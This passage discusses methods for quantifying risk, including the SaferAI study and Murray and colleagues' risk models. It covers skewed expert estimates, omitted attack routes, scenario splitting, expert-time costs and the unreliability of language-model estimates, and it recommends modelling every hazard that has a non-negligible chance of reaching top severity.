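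The human estimates in the SaferAI study were also very skewed. The mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, so a minority of extreme values largely determined it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when rare losses are enormous, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. Severity scores don't avoid this problem, because counting "catastrophic" as 5 is also an assumption about extreme losses, and a less visible one. A regulator can avoid some of the difficulty by limiting the probability of exceeding a given death toll, which doesn't require estimating a mean.

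Omissions from the model can also bias the estimate in either direction, because an attack looks too easy if the team forgets an obstacle and too hard if it forgets a route. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues give routes they haven't listed a probability of zero. They also ignore any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though easier attacks would presumably attract more people. In the example with 16 combinations, the mean would be $91 million instead of $73 million if these two quantities always rose and fell together.

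Splitting the scenario into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate, but experts may imagine different ways of completing it, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that makes no sense. The choice of scenarios also favours attacks that resemble past ones. Murray and colleagues consider this acceptable for the next 12 months, but it would be much harder to defend over the Delphi study's five years. A critic can at least read the list of steps and point to what is missing, which isn't possible with a severity score such as 8.6.

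The most practical objection is the amount of expert time required. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each of several experts with a rare combination of skills. Covering five scenarios for each of the Delphi study's 24 risks would require 120 models. Language models are much cheaper, but their estimates differ greatly from the human experts', so they are a risky substitute for now.

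Most organisations will therefore model only a few hazards and use ratings to choose them. A low mean severity can hide a small chance of disaster, so it would be safer to include every hazard that experts give more than a negligible chance of reaching the top severity level.
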